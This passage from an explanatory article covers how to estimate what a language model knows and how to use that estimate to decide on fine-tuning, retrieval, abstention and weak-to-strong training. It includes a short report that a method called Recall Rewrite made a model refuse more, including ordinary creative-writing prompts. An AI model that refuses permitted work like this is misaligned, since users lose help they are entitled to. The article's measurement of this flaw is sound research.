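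One compromise is to select unknown questions from every cluster. Pandia and colleagues tried something similar by taking the most improbable example from each cluster, but this didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Selecting questions with a tested estimate of what the model knows might work better.

### Does the geometry before fine-tuning predict the result?

Hidden states may also show which kinds of new fact a model can learn to generalize. Mehri and Schütze tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), using eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. For example, if Europe became "crab", Paris and Munich both belonged to "crab".

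They fine-tuned each model on the new labels for some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris could label Munich correctly only by using what it already represented about the two cities.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the hidden state at the subject's name. They reduced the states to 16 dimensions, trained the probe on some subjects and tested it on others, giving each answer equal weight. Their measure, pre-linearity, is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

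Within each model, the correlation between pre-linearity and accuracy on the new labels was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original relation, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appeared in a large body of text. Recall alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.63 to 0.74. Replacing the animal names with other kinds of words made almost no difference in the one model tested.

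The strong correlation is partly expected, because both measures test whether a classification learned from some subjects carries over to others, and the new labels divide the subjects exactly as the original answers do. The result is still useful for planning, because the probe takes much less compute than fine-tuning.

The correlation is measured across relations, so it can't be used to choose individual questions for a training set. There is also some evidence at the level of individual questions, since 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers were among the probe's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. But pre-linearity measures whether a probe can recover the answer from the hidden state, not whether that state resembles those of known questions, so a relation can have high pre-linearity even if its known and unknown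 questions don't form separate groups.

### When to retrieve documents

Instead of training a model on missing facts, one can give it documents when it needs them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced a nearest-neighbour method for deciding when to retrieve documents. They labelled questions by comparing a model's answers with and without retrieval. For a new question, they used text embeddings to find the most similar labelled questions and followed the majority label. Later methods use the model's internal signals. Yin and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Yao and colleagues that uses the model's latent uncertainty to decide when to retrieve.

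If retrieval uses hidden states instead of text embeddings, the nearest neighbours tend to have the same answer format as the new question. The reference set should therefore include, for each format, both questions the model answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly.

Labelling questions by whether documents help has an advantage over labelling them as known or unknown, because it accounts for the quality of the documents. The search may find nothing useful for a question the model can't answer, or a bad document may mislead the model on a question it could have answered alone. Known and unknown labels don't cover these cases, so using them for retrieval requires a separate estimate of how often the documents lead to a correct answer.

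### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 units and a search costs 1, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has documents. Let p be the probability that it answers correctly from memory. The expected costs are

- from memory: 10 · (1 − p)
- with retrieval: 1 + 10 · 0.1 = 2

Retrieval is cheaper when p is below 0.8. The same cut-off follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the model would have been right from memory, a needless retrieval costs 2, which includes the risk that the documents mislead it. If the model would have been wrong, a missed retrieval costs 10 − 2 = 8. In general, the best cut-off is

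p* = cost of a missed retrieval / (cost of a missed retrieval + cost of a needless one)

which here is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. This made-up collection of 1,000 questions shows the effect:

| Chance of being right from memory | Questions | Cost per question from memory | Cost per question with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 200 | 6 | 2 |
| 75% | 200 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 95% | 300 | 0.5 | 2 |

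Never retrieving would cost 4,700 units in total, and always retrieving would cost 2,000. A cut-off of 0.5 reduces the total to 1,650, and the best cut-off, 0.8, reduces it to 1,550. In this example, most of the saving over answering from memory comes from retrieval itself, and using the estimate to decide when to retrieve saves a further 22.5%. If searching were free, the best cut-off would rise to 0.9.

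The calculation needs calibrated probabilities. In the earlier calibration example, the model answered only 70% of the questions in the top band correctly, although the average prediction was 90%. With a cut-off of 0.8, the system would answer these questions from memory at an average cost of 3 per question, when retrieval would cost 2.

Whether to retrieve also depends on the base rate, the share of questions in a collection that the model knows. The same centroid score can mean a 95% chance that the model knows the answer in one collection and a 69% chance in another with a lower base rate. If the model nearly always answers known questions correctly, the system should answer from memory at that score in the first collection and retrieve in the second.

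Confident errors can prevent any cut-off from reaching the required accuracy. In the earlier example based on Llama's answers about people, no cut-off could make more than 71% of the "known" verdicts right. With these penalties, retrieving for every question would then be better.

### When to abstain

If no useful documents are available, the model can decline to answer. Suppose abstaining has an expected loss of 4 units, because the user has to look elsewhere. Abstaining is then better than answering from memory when 10 · (1 − p) is more than 4, or when p is below 0.6. With the documents in the example, abstaining would never be worthwhile, since retrieval has an expected loss of only 2. If documents led to a correct answer only half the time, retrieval would have an expected loss of 6, and abstaining would be the better choice for questions the model probably doesn't know.

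A model can also learn to signal its own uncertainty. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that samples five answers to each training question and uses the share that are correct as a knowledge score. Questions with a score of 1 get full weight in fine-tuning. Those with a score of 0 get a sixth of that weight, and their training answers end with a special "I don't know" token. The model still answers such questions but flags its answers as doubtful.

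The table shows the results for Llama 3.2-3B. The last column follows from the other three.

| Questions | Correct answers | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were justified | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 29.8% | 11.4% | 92.1% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 18.5% | 21.6% | 91.2% | 51% |
| SciQ (school science) | 62.6% | 3.7% | 78.3% | 22% |

Flags were often justified partly because the model was often wrong. Random flags would be justified 81.5% of the time on MedQA, but only 37.4% on SciQ. The flag is therefore most informative on SciQ, although it misses more than three quarters of the wrong answers there.

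Whether that is good enough depends on the penalties for abstaining and for answering wrongly. If the penalty is 4 points for abstaining and 10 for a wrong answer, abstaining saves 6 points when the answer would have been wrong and loses 4 when it would have been right. Abstaining on every flagged answer would then save about 410 points per 1,000 questions on SciQ and about 2,240 on HaluEval. But the model is wrong so often on HaluEval that abstaining from every question would save 3,020. With these penalties, the model should flag many more answers on HaluEval.

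Recall Rewrite can make a model refuse when it should answer. On a set of real questions and altered versions containing invented concepts, it raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused from 50.7% to 79.1%, but the share of refusals that were justified fell from 67.7% to 62.6%. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 were creative writing tasks, for which missing facts should rarely matter.

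A model that abstains when it lacks a fact should start answering when it receives that fact. *What Models Know* tested this by adding the relevant knowledge to the prompt. On HaluEval, the model then flagged 3.5% of correct answers, down from 11.4%. A hidden-state estimate needs separate references for prompts with documents, because the documents change the hidden state at the end of the question.

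### When to trust the model over a weaker supervisor

An estimate of knowledge can also help choose between two sources of training labels. In weak-to-strong training, researchers fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker one. This is meant to represent a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. The weaker model's labels contain errors, so always using them can train the strong model to give wrong answers even when it already knows the right ones.

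In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a strong model on its own label when it probably knew the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen-14B to predict whether its answers would be correct, using ARC science questions with established answers. When the predicted probability was above 0.8, the model trained on its own label. Otherwise, it trained on the weaker model's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of examples with similar hidden states. The prediction came from fine-tuning the whole model, not from distances to labelled groups.

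The tasks were to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The table shows accuracy when the weaker model was Qwen-1.8B.

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model on its own | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Strong model, always using weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Same, plus training to predict its own correctness | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Full selective method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
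| Strong model, trained on correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method beat always using weak labels by about 2.5 points on all three tasks. Training the strong model to predict its own correctness produced much of this gain, even when the predictions weren't used to choose labels. Choosing and adjusting the labels added only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so the extra training on ARC, which has reliable labels, may explain a good part of the improvement.

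The fixed cut-off of 0.8 could also be improved. To minimise wrong labels, the strong model should use its own label whenever that label is more likely to be right than the supervisor's. Qwen-1.8B was right 83.8% of the time on SciQ, so a cut-off of 0.8 is slightly too low on average. GPT-2, which Lang and colleagues also used as a supervisor, was right only 64.7% of the time, so its cut-off should be closer to 0.65. Ideally, the cut-off would vary from question to question, since a weak supervisor can be much less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones.

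The strong model's estimate also has to be accurate on the new task. The predictor trained on ARC had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA, but only 0.48 on GSM8K arithmetic, where a predictor trained on GSM8K reached 0.69. On arithmetic, the ARC predictor would therefore be no better than chance at deciding when the strong model should overrule its supervisor. Checking the estimate's accuracy on a new task requires questions with reliable answers, which may be hard to get for tasks that people can't judge well.
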